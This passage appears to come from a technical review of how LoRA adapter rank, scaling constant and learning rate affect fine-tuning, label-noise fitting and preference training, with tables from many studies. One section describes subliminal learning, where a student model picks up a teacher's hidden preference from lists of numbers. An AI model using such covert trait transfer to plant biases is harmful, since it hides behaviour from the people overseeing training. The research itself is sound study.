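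If the model in training had just written both answers itself, the reinforcement-learning argument would apply again, and each pair would add at most one bit about the annotator's taste. That limit would not prevent the model from copying the annotator's style, because picking one habit from a list of a thousand takes only about ten bits.

### When a rank sweep is also a learning-rate sweep

If quality falls as rank rises, the cause may be the added capacity, but the training steps may also have become too large. Whether the steps become too large depends on $\alpha$, the constant that scales the correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$.

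The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, $b_1a_1^\top + \dots + b_ra_r^\top$, where each $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and each $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. At the start, every $b_i$ is zero and every $a_i$ is random. $G$ now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. The gradient for $b_i$ is then $\frac{\alpha}{r}Ga_i$, and the gradient for $a_i$ is zero because $b_i$ is zero.

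Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its own typical size. Its first step moves every entry of $b_i$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the factor $\alpha/r$ has no effect on the size of that step. It still multiplies the result, and the matrix changes by

$$\Delta W = -\,\eta\,\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\operatorname{sign}(Ga_i)\,a_i^\top$$

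This is $\eta\alpha$ times an average of $r$ random terms that all have the same expected value. With $\alpha$ fixed, a higher rank averages over more terms, which makes the first update less noisy but no larger on average. The Thinking Machines runs kept $\alpha$ at 32, and their early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

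Many developers instead raise $\alpha$ along with the rank, for example by setting $\alpha = 2r$. The $1/r$ then disappears, the average becomes a plain sum, and the expected first update grows in proportion to the rank:

| Rank | $\alpha/r$ when $\alpha = 32$ | First update, relative to rank 16 | $\alpha/r$ when $\alpha = 2r$ | First update, relative to rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
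| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

Someone who finds a good learning rate at rank 16 and reuses it at rank 256 under the second rule starts with steps that are 16 times as large. The model may get worse for that reason alone.

The correction needed over a whole run is smaller than 16-fold. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) analyzed training after the first step, when $A$ is also changing. The change in the output then grows with the square of the learning rate, so with $\alpha/r$ held constant, quadrupling the rank requires halving the learning rate. Their analysis assumes a simplified Adam and very large matrices, but when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu3, the best learning rate also fell as rank rose with $\alpha/r$ constant, and stayed about the same with $\alpha$ fixed. Thinking Machines likewise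 found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

Fixing $\alpha$ may not be better than scaling it with rank. Biderman and colleagues tried three values at rank 256, and $\alpha = 512$ beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also recommends $\alpha = 2r$ at high ranks. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, adapters of every rank added prominent directions that the original model's weight matrices lacked. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) attributes LoRA's usual need for high learning rates to values of $\alpha$ that are too small. Thinking Machines, however, could not improve on $\alpha = 32$. Under either rule, comparing ranks requires a separate learning-rate search at each rank, which many studies skip because it multiplies the number of runs.

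### A plateau, and two declines that tuning removed

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained two Qwen3 models on two of their customers' tasks, with 5,000 examples and one epoch. They varied the rank from 8 to 128, with $\alpha$ fixed at 32 and the learning rate at 0.001. Held-out loss fell as the rank rose to 64, then levelled off. Compared with rank 64, loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and at most 0.003 higher at rank 32. At rank 128, it was lower in three of the four combinations of model and task, but by less than 0.001, and slightly higher in the fourth.

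In this sweep, they did not try other learning rates or measure the quality of the answers. In a separate experiment, they varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) to check whether lower loss goes with better answers. For a given model and training method, it did, with correlations between loss and a judge model's scores ranging from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. The relationship did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received worse scores from the judge.

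The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear that loss can detect copied style. O'Neill and colleagues built their training answers by revising each draft until it passed the task's own evaluation, which they later used for scoring. A model that predicts those answers well should therefore score well on that evaluation, whether it measures substance or form. Ordinary annotators' answers are not filtered this way.

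Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, saw results decline at a higher rank. He trained adapters to answer questions about 99 documents without having the documents at hand. Capacity had clearly mattered on smaller collections. At rank 64, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 71.1% with 25 documents to 50.0% with 50, and doubling the rank raised it to 64.0%. When he doubled the rank again for the full collection, the result got worse.

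| Rank | Learning rate | Correct answers, 99 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

He first suspected that the rank-256 run had cut off some of the longer training examples, but a count showed no truncated questions or answers. Halving the learning rate then turned the nine-point loss into a six-point gain. That gain may overstate the larger adapter's advantage, since he did not report rank 128 at the lower rate. Every result also comes from a single run. He gives $\alpha$ as 20 but does not say whether his software divides it by the rank. If it does not, Chen and colleagues would predict the need for a lower learning rate at rank 256.

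Figuerola Hurtado got larger gains by changing the training answers. On a set of 15 documents, he shortened the answers to between one and six words and removed trivia and duplicates. This raised overall accuracy from 57.7% to 85.7%, while doubling the rank from 32 to 64 had added about 3 points. His lenient scoring could favour short answers, but their advantage grew when he rescored saved predictions under a stricter rule. The wording of labels can thus affect measured quality much more than adapter size does, even when the facts are the same.

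The other decline concerned something closer to copied style. In subliminal learning, researchers instruct a teacher model to love, say, cats and have it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists often comes to prefer cats as well. Nief and colleagues had found that this effect rose with rank, peaked and then fell, the same shape as the overshoot people fear in preference training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a separate learning-rate search at each rank, and the peak disappeared. For all four animals tested, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With about 25,800 lists, the rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student.

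Feng and colleagues set $\alpha = r$, which keeps $\alpha/r$ constant, so lower ranks needed higher learning rates. A single shared rate would have held back the smallest adapters and made a middle rank look best. With DPO on selected preference pairs, low-rank adapters again transferred the teacher's bias more strongly than full fine-tuning did, but the differences among ranks were smaller. A larger $\beta$, which should keep the model closer to its starting point, also strengthened the bias.

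These results are evidence against the idea that a small adapter protects a model from its teacher's quirks. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a model pushes it towards simple explanations of its data, and "the writer loves cats" is a simple one. "The annotator likes headings" might be another. But for each student, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest bias while keeping its writing coherent. Their curves therefore show how much bias an adapter of a given rank can pick up, which may be more than it would pick up at the learning rate a developer would choose. Unlike an annotator's style, a love of cats also doesn't visibly appear in the training text.

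### A collapse at rank 128

The sharpest drop comes from reinforcement learning. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and a reward mainly for correct answers. They also measured each update's effective rank, the number of directions it really uses. The measure starts from the singular values of the update, which give its strength in each direction. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total squared strength, the effective rank is

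$$\rho = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 2. If one of them has 90% of the squared strength, the effective rank is about 1.4.

| Nominal rank | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 7.1 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 10.2 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 9.7 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

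The high scores at ranks 1 and 4 fit the storage argument. Eight attempts at 5,399 problems yield about 43,000 verdicts, far fewer than the rank-1 adapter's 2.7 million parameters. Higher-rank adapters also used few of their directions, only about 18 of 256 at the top of the range.

The full sweep used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Kazakov and Javat repeated ranks 8, 64 and 256 with a second seed. Rank 64 scored 73.8%, close to its first result, and rank 256 again stayed near zero. The collapse at rank 128 was seen with only one seed. Full fine-tuning in this set-up scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5% with three different seeds, so the five-point drop from rank 8 to rank 64 could be chance. The collapse is much too large to be explained that way.

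Too much capacity is an unlikely cause. Full fine-tuning did not collapse, even though it changes about 8 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the rank-256 adapter. The failure doesn't look like overfitting either. Kazakov and Javat tracked accuracy during training in a variant with four times as many attempts per training step. At ranks 64, 128 and 256 it stayed near zero throughout, so those adapters never began to learn.

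The learning rate may still explain the collapse, though not in the simple way described above. Kazakov and Javat kept $\alpha$ at 32, so the expected first update should have been the same at every rank. They used one learning rate for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each could move the point of collapse. Thinking Machines, which searched for the best rate, had no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. An earlier abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributed the collapse to high-rank adapters earning their rewards through degenerate solutions. The later version drops that explanation, which would be hard to reconcile with adapters that earned almost no reward for correct answers. The later version also rules out a threshold in effective rank, since the collapsed rank-256 adapter used more directions than the working one at rank 64.

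A smaller result from the same study is more directly relevant to overfitting. Kazakov and Javat tested some of the trained models on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The fully fine-tuned model solved 1.35% of them on average and the rank-16 adapter 9.95%, although the two had scored almost the same on problems like those in training (77.3% and 76.2%). That is too few problems to be conclusive, but it suggests that a model can match another on familiar problems and still do much worse on unfamiliar ones. The rewards in this study came from checking answers against known solutions. Human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements, which a larger adapter may fit too.

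## Rank sweeps on mislabelled and disputed examples

An adapter can reproduce an accidental labelling error only by memorizing the example, but it may learn an annotator's unusual opinion as a rule that covers hundreds of labels. Extra rank should therefore matter most for reproducing accidental errors.

### Wrong labels and double descent

As a model's capacity grows, its error on new data usually falls at first, because the model captures more of the real pattern. It then rises as the model starts to fit accidents of its training set. In many neural networks the error later falls a second time, which researchers call double descent. The peak tends to come near the interpolation threshold, the capacity at which a model can first fit all its training data, and wrong labels make it higher. (Chang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-GGPO*, use the same name for test loss that rises and falls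 during a single training run at rank 8.)

If adapters behave this way, a developer whose adapter is already past the peak should raise the rank further. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, tested this on DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier with 5.7 million parameters. The training data were 5,000 small pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Ma replaced a fifth of the labels with random wrong ones, trained each adapter for 40 epochs, and tested it on correctly labelled pictures. Ma also trained adapters on correct labels for comparison.

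| Rank | Fit to training labels, a fifth wrong | Test accuracy | Test loss (nats) | Test loss after training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adapter) | 66.5% | 57.1% | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 74.6% | 60.4% | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 58.7% | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 88.7% | 57.1% | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| 24 | 99.9% | 53.7% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 100% | 53.9% | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| 192 | 100% | 55.4% | 2.07 | 1.52 |
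| 768 | 100% | 57.5% | 1.95 | not run |

80% of the training labels are correct, so any adapter that matches more than 80% of them has fitted some wrong ones. The rank-4 adapter matches slightly more than 80% of the labels, and the rank-24 adapter matches nearly all of them. Test accuracy falls by five points from rank 4 to rank 24.

Between ranks 1 and 64, loss rose by 0.53 nats with wrong labels and by 0.32 with correct ones, so wrong labels don't explain all of the rise. Accuracy separates the two cases better, since it fell by 6.5 points with wrong labels and by 1.4 with correct ones. Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and when Ma corrected for overconfidence, about half of the rise with correct labels disappeared, compared with 17% of the rise with wrong ones.

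### Where a higher rank starts to help again

On DeiT-Tiny, the second descent begins soon after rank 64 and is slow. An adapter can express any change to these matrices at rank 192, their full rank, but by that rank the loss had fallen from its peak by only 6% of the amount it rose between rank 1 and the peak. Ma continued to rank 768, where the parameters beyond rank 192 are redundant, and the loss fell by 28% of that rise.

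By that point the adapter no longer saves any parameters. Each adapted matrix has $3d$ rows and $d$ columns, with $d = 192$, so ordinary fine-tuning trains $3d^2$ numbers per matrix. A rank-$r$ adapter trains $r(3d + d) = 4dr$, which reaches the same total at $r = 0.75d$, or 144. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrices gave a test loss of 1.98, lower than the loss at every rank Ma tested between 64 and 144. A developer past the peak would therefore do better to switch to ordinary fine-tuning or drop to rank 1, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.40 nats.

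The results were less favourable to rank 1 when Ma trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to sort 5,000 news items by topic, again with a fifth of the labels wrong.

| Rank | Trained weights, relative to ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrices | Test loss (nats) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.483 | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.502 | 83.3% |
| 64 | 6% | 0.538 | 83.0% |
| 448 | 42% | 0.480 | 86.0% |
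| 1,075 | 100% | 0.457 | 87.0% |
| 1,792 | 167% | 0.438 | 87.8% |
| 3,584 | 333% | 0.455 | 87.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 0.422 | 87.2% |

Here the second descent did bring the loss below its level at rank 1, though ordinary fine-tuning still had the lowest loss. Ma tested nothing between ranks 64 and 448, so the peak could be at a rank well above 64. Rank 1 may also look better than it should relative to ranks 8 and 64. Its adapter matched 80.7% of the training labels, compared with 80.3% for a model with no adapter, so it had learned very little and had hardly begun to fit the wrong labels.

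Developers usually choose ranks from the top three rows of this table. Within that range, higher rank gave worse results on noisy labels for both models. GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, did best at rank 8 on the same news task. Above rank 8, its loss rose all the way to full rank, with no second descent.

### Stopping before the wrong labels

Ma used a single learning rate for the main sweep, which can distort a comparison of ranks. In a further test on DeiT-Tiny, Ma chose the learning rate, weight decay (which slightly shrinks the weights during training) and stopping point separately for each rank. The rise in loss shrank from 0.53 to 0.16 nats, but loss was still lowest at rank 1 and increased with every step up in rank. The chosen rank-1 runs stopped after about 12 epochs, and those at ranks 64 and above after about 3. All stopped before fitting the whole training set.

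Most of the damage at high rank therefore came from training for too long at unsuitable settings. But Ma chose the settings using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, whereas a developer with preference data often has only more labels from the same annotators. If those annotators make random mistakes, the developer can still use their held-out labels to judge roughly when to stop, because random mistakes don't consistently favour one adapter over another. As in the earlier toy example, those labels would not reveal a habit the annotators share.

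*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for stopping early. Examples with correct labels push the weights in similar directions, so the adapter learns what they have in common first. Random errors each push in a different direction, and the adapter fits them later. When Steele trained a rank-8 adapter on news items with 30% of the labels wrong, the loss on correct labels fell quickly. The loss on wrong labels levelled off and then fell too, and this later fall began sooner at higher ranks.

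The theory also predicts the best rank. For $n$ examples, a matrix of width $d$ and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, the expected error is roughly

$$r^{-2s} + \frac{rd}{n} + \frac{\eta\, rd}{n}$$

where $s$ describes how well a low-rank correction can capture the real pattern. The first term is the error from having too little capacity. The other two grow with rank, because a larger adapter fits more of the accidents in its sample and more of the wrong labels. Error is lowest when the rank is proportional to

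$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2s+1)}$$

The predicted best rank falls slightly as $\eta$ grows. With $s = 1$, raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 30% lowers it by about 8%. Steele's best rank on the news data was about 8, but the sweep used only one noise level and so did not test this prediction. In Ma's experiments on DeiT-Tiny, the best rank was 1, the lowest possible, whether 10% or 60% of the labels were wrong. A high rank hurt performance more when more labels were wrong.

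### A hundred opinions on each item

People also disagree about labels when nobody has made a mistake. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied such cases with ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of its sentence pairs. The pairs come from MNLI, which Geva and colleagues also used, and from SNLI, which has the same task and the same three possible answers. If $p_c$ is the share of labels for answer $c$, the annotation entropy of a pair is

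$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A pair's entropy is zero when everyone agrees and 1.10 when the three answers are equally popular. A split of 90, 8 and 2 gives 0.38, and a split of 50, 40 and 10 gives 0.94. Steele calls a pair contested if its entropy is at least 0.7. An even split between two answers gives only 0.69, so every contested pair has votes for all three. Preference labels usually allow only two choices, so even the most disputed preference pair would fall below the threshold.

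Steele trained six language models on about 1,200 of these pairs, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, and treated the majority vote as the correct answer for each ChaosNLI pair. Over five epochs, Steele recorded each pair's loss at 39 points and averaged the readings into a score called the area under the loss curve. A low score means the model learned the pair quickly. In all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, pairs with higher entropy tended to have higher scores, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.43.

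LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the loss on contested pairs in opposite directions. The table shows the average change in loss on the SNLI pairs from the first measurement to the last. "Clean" pairs have an entropy below 0.4.

| Model | Contested, rank 4 | Contested, rank 16 | Contested, full fine-tuning | Clean, rank 4 | Clean, rank 16 | Clean, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | +0.058 | +0.119 | −0.547 | −0.335 | −0.454 | −0.983 |
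| BERT | +0.076 | +0.161 | −0.711 | −0.135 | −0.285 | −1.016 |
| RoBERTa | +0.170 | +0.161 | −0.751 | −0.586 | −0.675 | −1.054 |
| DeBERTa v3 | +0.019 | +0.050 | −0.047 | −0.048 | −0.161 | −0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.085 | +0.112 | not run | −0.412 | −0.508 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.098 | +0.131 | not run | −0.467 | −0.553 | not run |

Steele calls the rise "un-learning". At rank 4, the rise was about the same when RoBERTa trained on all 100 opinions (0.176) as when it trained on the majority answer (0.170), so it doesn't come from reducing a divided vote to a single answer.

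### Why the correlation grows when the rise disappears

For RoBERTa on SNLI, the correlation between entropy and average loss was 0.31 at rank 4, 0.35 at rank 16 and 0.43 with full fine-tuning. The link with disagreement can be strongest with full fine-tuning, even though contested pairs no longer get worse there, because the correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, which can stay the same when every loss falls.

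Suppose a clean pair and a contested pair both start with a loss of 1.1. With a small adapter, the clean pair might end at 0.5 and the contested one at 1.3. With full fine-tuning, they might end at 0.1 and 0.4. The contested pair has the higher average loss in both cases, but its loss rises only with the small adapter. Steele attributes the weaker correlation at low rank to small adapters barely separating easy examples from hard ones. At rank 1, BERT got 33% of held-out pairs right, which is no better than guessing, and its correlation was 0.11.

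The reason contested pairs get worse under LoRA is less clear. Steele mainly blames the limit on rank. If that were the cause, the pairs should have worsened less at rank 16 than at rank 4, but they worsened more in eight of the nine comparisons across the two datasets. The learning rate may be responsible. Steele used the same one for every method, but LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have been at an earlier stage of training. A model that has learned the common pattern becomes more confident, which raises its loss on pairs where the majority vote goes against that pattern, and it may fit those pairs only later. Training the adapters for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would test this.

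Steele measured these losses on pairs in the training set, so full fine-tuning may have lowered them partly by memorising the answers. It was still the better method on held-out pairs. In one set of RoBERTa runs, accuracy rose from 45% at rank 1 to 61% at rank 16, was 60% at rank 32, and reached 67% with full fine-tuning. More capacity helped here, whereas it mostly hurt in Ma's experiments. The low learning rate probably held back the smallest adapters, but the labels also differed, since a majority of 100 votes on a difficult sentence is more informative than a randomly chosen picture category.

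### Human errors and annotator habits

Random errors are useful in experiments because researchers know exactly which labels are wrong, but people's mistakes are less random. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets for remote sensing image* (2023), 32 people labelled aerial and satellite images, and their errors clustered in particular categories and images. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes pictures of deer that people often labelled as horses, the most similar category. A model could predict some of these wrong labels for pictures it had not trained on, because it had learned the confusion from other examples. This was rare with artificial errors.

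Labelling errors can be easier to learn when they follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks fitted human errors more readily than artificial ones at the same noise level. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that networks coped well with uniformly random errors but were harmed more by errors that depended on what an example looked like.

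Ma repeated the DeiT-Tiny sweep with human labels for CIFAR-100, about 40% of which were wrong. Rank 1 was again best, with a test accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 48.0% at rank 64, so low rank can help with human errors too. The rise in loss was larger than with artificial errors, but there were twice as many wrong labels. Ma did not report which errors the rank-1 adapter had learned. The adapter may have learned the common confusions but not the isolated slips.

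An annotator's style is more regular still, so even a rank-1 adapter may be able to learn it, as one learned a love of cats in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. If so, lowering the rank would remove isolated mistakes but not the annotator's style.

The same problem limits Steele's proposed method for finding wrong labels, which trains one adapter at rank 4 and another at rank 16, then flags the examples that only the larger one fits. On news items with 30% random errors, about 91% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the method found about 91% of all the wrong ones. If both adapters learned an annotator's habit, they would fit the resulting labels equally well, and the method would flag none of them. Steele tested only random errors and lists this as a limitation.

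ChaosNLI doesn't represent a single annotator's opinion either, because a majority of 100 votes largely averages out individual habits. Many preference datasets, by contrast, have only one label per pair. If people are split 60 to 40 on a pair, an annotator picked at random has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the majority, and may disagree in the same way on every similar pair.

All these experiments involved classification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The closest equivalent in preference training is a reward model. DPO is less similar, because its adapter can also learn style from the wording of the answers.

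## What happens when rank is varied in preference training

No known study of preference training varies adapter rank while measuring either how much the model copies annotators' style or how people judge its answers in blind comparisons. However, four studies that varied rank for other reasons give some idea of what happens.

Three of the four rank sweeps used DPO. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares ranks on school mathematics problems, and *LoRTA* (2024) compares them on a public set of preference pairs, using a more compact relative of LoRA. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues trained models to do one kind of task and refuse everything else. In the fourth sweep, from *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), Blair, Procaccia and Tambe trained a model to predict which opinions a person will agree with, not to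 generate text.

| Study | Task | Ranks | Scaling rule and seeds | Measure | As rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* | School mathematics | 4, 16, 64 | – | Correct answers | Nearly flat |
| *LoRTA* | General questions | 1 and above | – | Held-out DPO loss, judge model's score | Up and down, no overall gain |
| Yunis and colleagues | One permitted task, refusal of others | Shown only in a figure | Not stated | Accuracy, ROUGE, refusals | Rises with DPO |
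| Blair and colleagues | Predicting agreement | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | α = 3r, one seed | Agreement with real votes | Peaks at 16 |

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, the study of more than 300 training runs, provides no results for this table. It tried ranks 8, 16 and 32 for DPO, but only to choose its settings, and it did not publish a curve of results by rank.

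### Three sweeps with DPO

Rank hardly affected DPO's accuracy on mathematics. With Llama-3-8B, DPO solved 63.5% of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test at rank 4, 64.4% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64, a difference of 11 problems between the best and worst ranks. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (ADPO) had a larger effect by changing the loss. Ordinary DPO compares two whole answers, whereas ADPO cuts each answer into as many as 256 pieces and compares them piece by piece. At rank 16, ADPO solved 68.1% of the problems, a gain of 3.7 points over DPO and more than four times the gap between DPO's best and worst ranks. ADPO's lead was wider at higher ranks, so how much a bigger adapter helps can depend on the loss.

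This is a weak test of overfitting to style, because a solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whatever the annotator's taste. The preference pairs in the *LoRTA* experiments were closer to ordinary chat. To save parameters, LoRTA describes the corrections to many matrices together, as one low-rank table with more than two dimensions. At rank 1 it trained about 4,000 parameters in Llama-2-7B, compared with 524,000 for an ordinary LoRA adapter, and reached a held-out DPO loss similar to the ordinary adapter's 0.44. DPO loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, so both adapters had learned a good deal about which answers the labels favoured.

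At the earlier rate of about 2 bits per parameter, 4,000 parameters hold about 8,000 bits. That leaves little room to memorise individual examples, so most of what the adapter learned was probably a general rule. The held-out loss can't show whether that rule concerned quality or style. If different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, for instance, the adapter could lower the loss just by recognising which model wrote each one.

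Higher ranks brought no improvement on these pairs, unlike in the same paper's experiments with instruction data. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives another example where a higher rank can help with instruction data. Its adapters for Gemma-2-9B were trained on 10,000 written answers for three epochs, and the final training loss fell steadily from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32. The paper sets α = 2r and treats rank as the only variable, but that rule also makes the early updates larger at higher ranks, so part of the fall may come from faster training. Some of it may also come from memorising, since the loss was measured on answers the model had seen three times.

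Yunis and colleagues found the clearest benefit from higher rank. They built preference pairs for Mistral-7B from ordinary datasets. For requests within the permitted task, the chosen answer was the dataset's own and the rejected one was "I cannot answer that." For all other requests, these were swapped. When the permitted task was judging sentiment, both accuracy and the refusal rate appeared to rise with rank. When it was summarising, the rise was very slight.

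Here, though, copying a stock phrase was part of the aim, because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if words such as "cannot" or "sorry" appeared in its first 30 characters. A larger adapter that became better at this would look worse in a test for copied style. The researchers also chose the learning rate and number of steps at a default rank of 16 and don't say whether α changed during the sweep, so the higher ranks may have learned faster as well as having more capacity.

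Yunis and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, a method that changes a model's internal activity on unwanted requests until it no longer resembles the original. It did best at a middle rank, and they suspect that optimisation becomes harder above that point. No annotator's taste was involved, so a peak at a middle rank doesn't by itself indicate overfitting to style.

The studies also adapted different matrices, so their ranks aren't directly comparable. Yunis and colleagues put their DPO adapters on every matrix in all 32 layers, while Blair and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer. Placement can matter too. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), adapters of equal capacity gave different results after DPO depending on which block of layers they occupied.

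### The peak at rank 16

Blair and colleagues trained an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Such models normally place texts with similar meanings close together, but they wanted distance to reflect agreement, so that a person's own comment would lie near the comments that person would support. Two comments on the minimum wage can differ only by the word "not" and still draw support from different people.

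The researchers tested what existing models relied on by having GPT-4o rewrite real comments in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion. A model passes if it places the first version closer to the original. Three widely used embedding models passed only 6% to 27% of these tests, although they had predicted people's real votes correctly 58% to 60% of the time. People who agree often use similar words, so a model can predict their votes fairly well from wording alone. Sentence-T5-XL, which the researchers later trained, passed 48% of the tests.

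They then trained it on 750 artificial examples of the same kind, in 46 steps, and tested it on real votes from 11 online discussions. With a rank-16 adapter, it predicted those votes correctly 68.6% of the time on average, up from 65.2% before training. It also passed 80.0% of the tests that set opinion against wording. For the rank sweep, they kept every other setting at the value they had chosen together with rank 16.

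| Rank | α | First update, relative to rank 16 | Accuracy on real votes | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 67.6% | +2.4 points |
| 8 | 24 | 0.5 | 68.3% | +3.1 points |
| 16 | 48 | 1 | 68.7% | +3.5 points |
| 32 | 96 | 2 | 67.1% | +1.9 points |
| 64 | 192 | 4 | 63.8% | −1.4 points |

This is the closest result in preference training to the feared curve. In human votes, the model did worse at rank 64 than before training. The sweep used one seed, but five runs at rank 16 had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so the drop at rank 64 is unlikely to be chance, though ranks 8 and 16 may be equally good. Blair and colleagues attribute the drop to 750 examples being too few to constrain so many parameters, and to the extra capacity beginning to overwrite what the model had already learned.

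The table's third column, which assumes the usual Adam optimiser, suggests another explanation. The size of the first update grew with the rank because α did, while the learning rate stayed at the value that suited rank 16. Accuracy could therefore peak at rank 16 even if capacity made no difference, because adapters with lower ranks may have learned too little in 46 steps and the weights of those with higher ranks may have moved too far.

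The search that selected the settings is fairer to the larger adapters. It covered five ranks, four learning rates and five amounts of data. Chen and colleagues' rule implies that a rank-64 adapter needs about half the learning rate of a rank-16 one here, or 0.0000625, and the search included a close value, 0.00005. Rank 16 still performed best. But Blair and colleagues report only the best combination, so a well-tuned rank-64 adapter might have scored within a tenth of a point of it.

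Another experiment shows that rank 64 isn't harmful in itself. They repeated the search with easier training examples, in which the comment with the same opinion also had similar wording. This time the search selected rank 64, with a tenth of the earlier learning rate and 2,000 examples. The resulting model predicted 67.0% of real votes, compared with 63.8% for rank 64 in the sweep. It did much worse when opinion and wording conflicted, passing 59.3% of those tests, because its training examples had never required it to separate the two.

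### A habit in the training examples

A third possible reason for the drop at rank 64 is closer to overfitting to style. In the original training examples, the rejected comment always looked more like the person's own, so a model could learn the false general rule that similar wording is a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues stopped training early to avoid this. An adapter with larger updates or more capacity might learn this rule sooner.

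The rule would help on the artificial tests, where opinion and wording conflict, but hurt on real votes, because people who agree tend to use similar words. If the rank-64 adapter had learned the rule, its score on the artificial tests should have stayed high while its accuracy on votes fell. If training had damaged the model more generally, both should have fallen. The published sweep gives only the accuracy on votes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

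The researchers did publish both scores for a related experiment in which they left the embedding model unchanged. They learned a linear map from the votes on each topic, which reduced every text's position to a small number of coordinates, and predicted that people would prefer the comments closest to their own. The number of coordinates is the rank of this map. Accuracy on votes rose up to rank 20 and then levelled off, without the steep drop of the adapter sweep. They then tried three other ways of predicting votes from the same frozen positions:

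| Method | Accuracy on real votes | Accuracy when opinion and wording conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, distance | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Separate linear maps for the person's text and the comment | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| One non-linear map, distance | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| One linear map, inner product | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Separate maps, which have twice as many parameters, did almost as well on ordinary votes but lost more than seven points when wording was misleading. The non-linear map, which is even more flexible, lost almost 15. Testing only on ordinary votes would have missed most of these drops.

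The last row complicates the link with capacity. The inner product, which measures how far two positions point in the same direction, has no more parameters than the first version, but it also lost almost eight points on the conflicting cases. The form of a model can therefore encourage reliance on wording as much as its number of parameters can. All these maps were much simpler than an adapter inside a language model, so the result supports the worry about capacity but doesn't show that LoRA behaves the same way.

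### How much style DPO copies at a single rank

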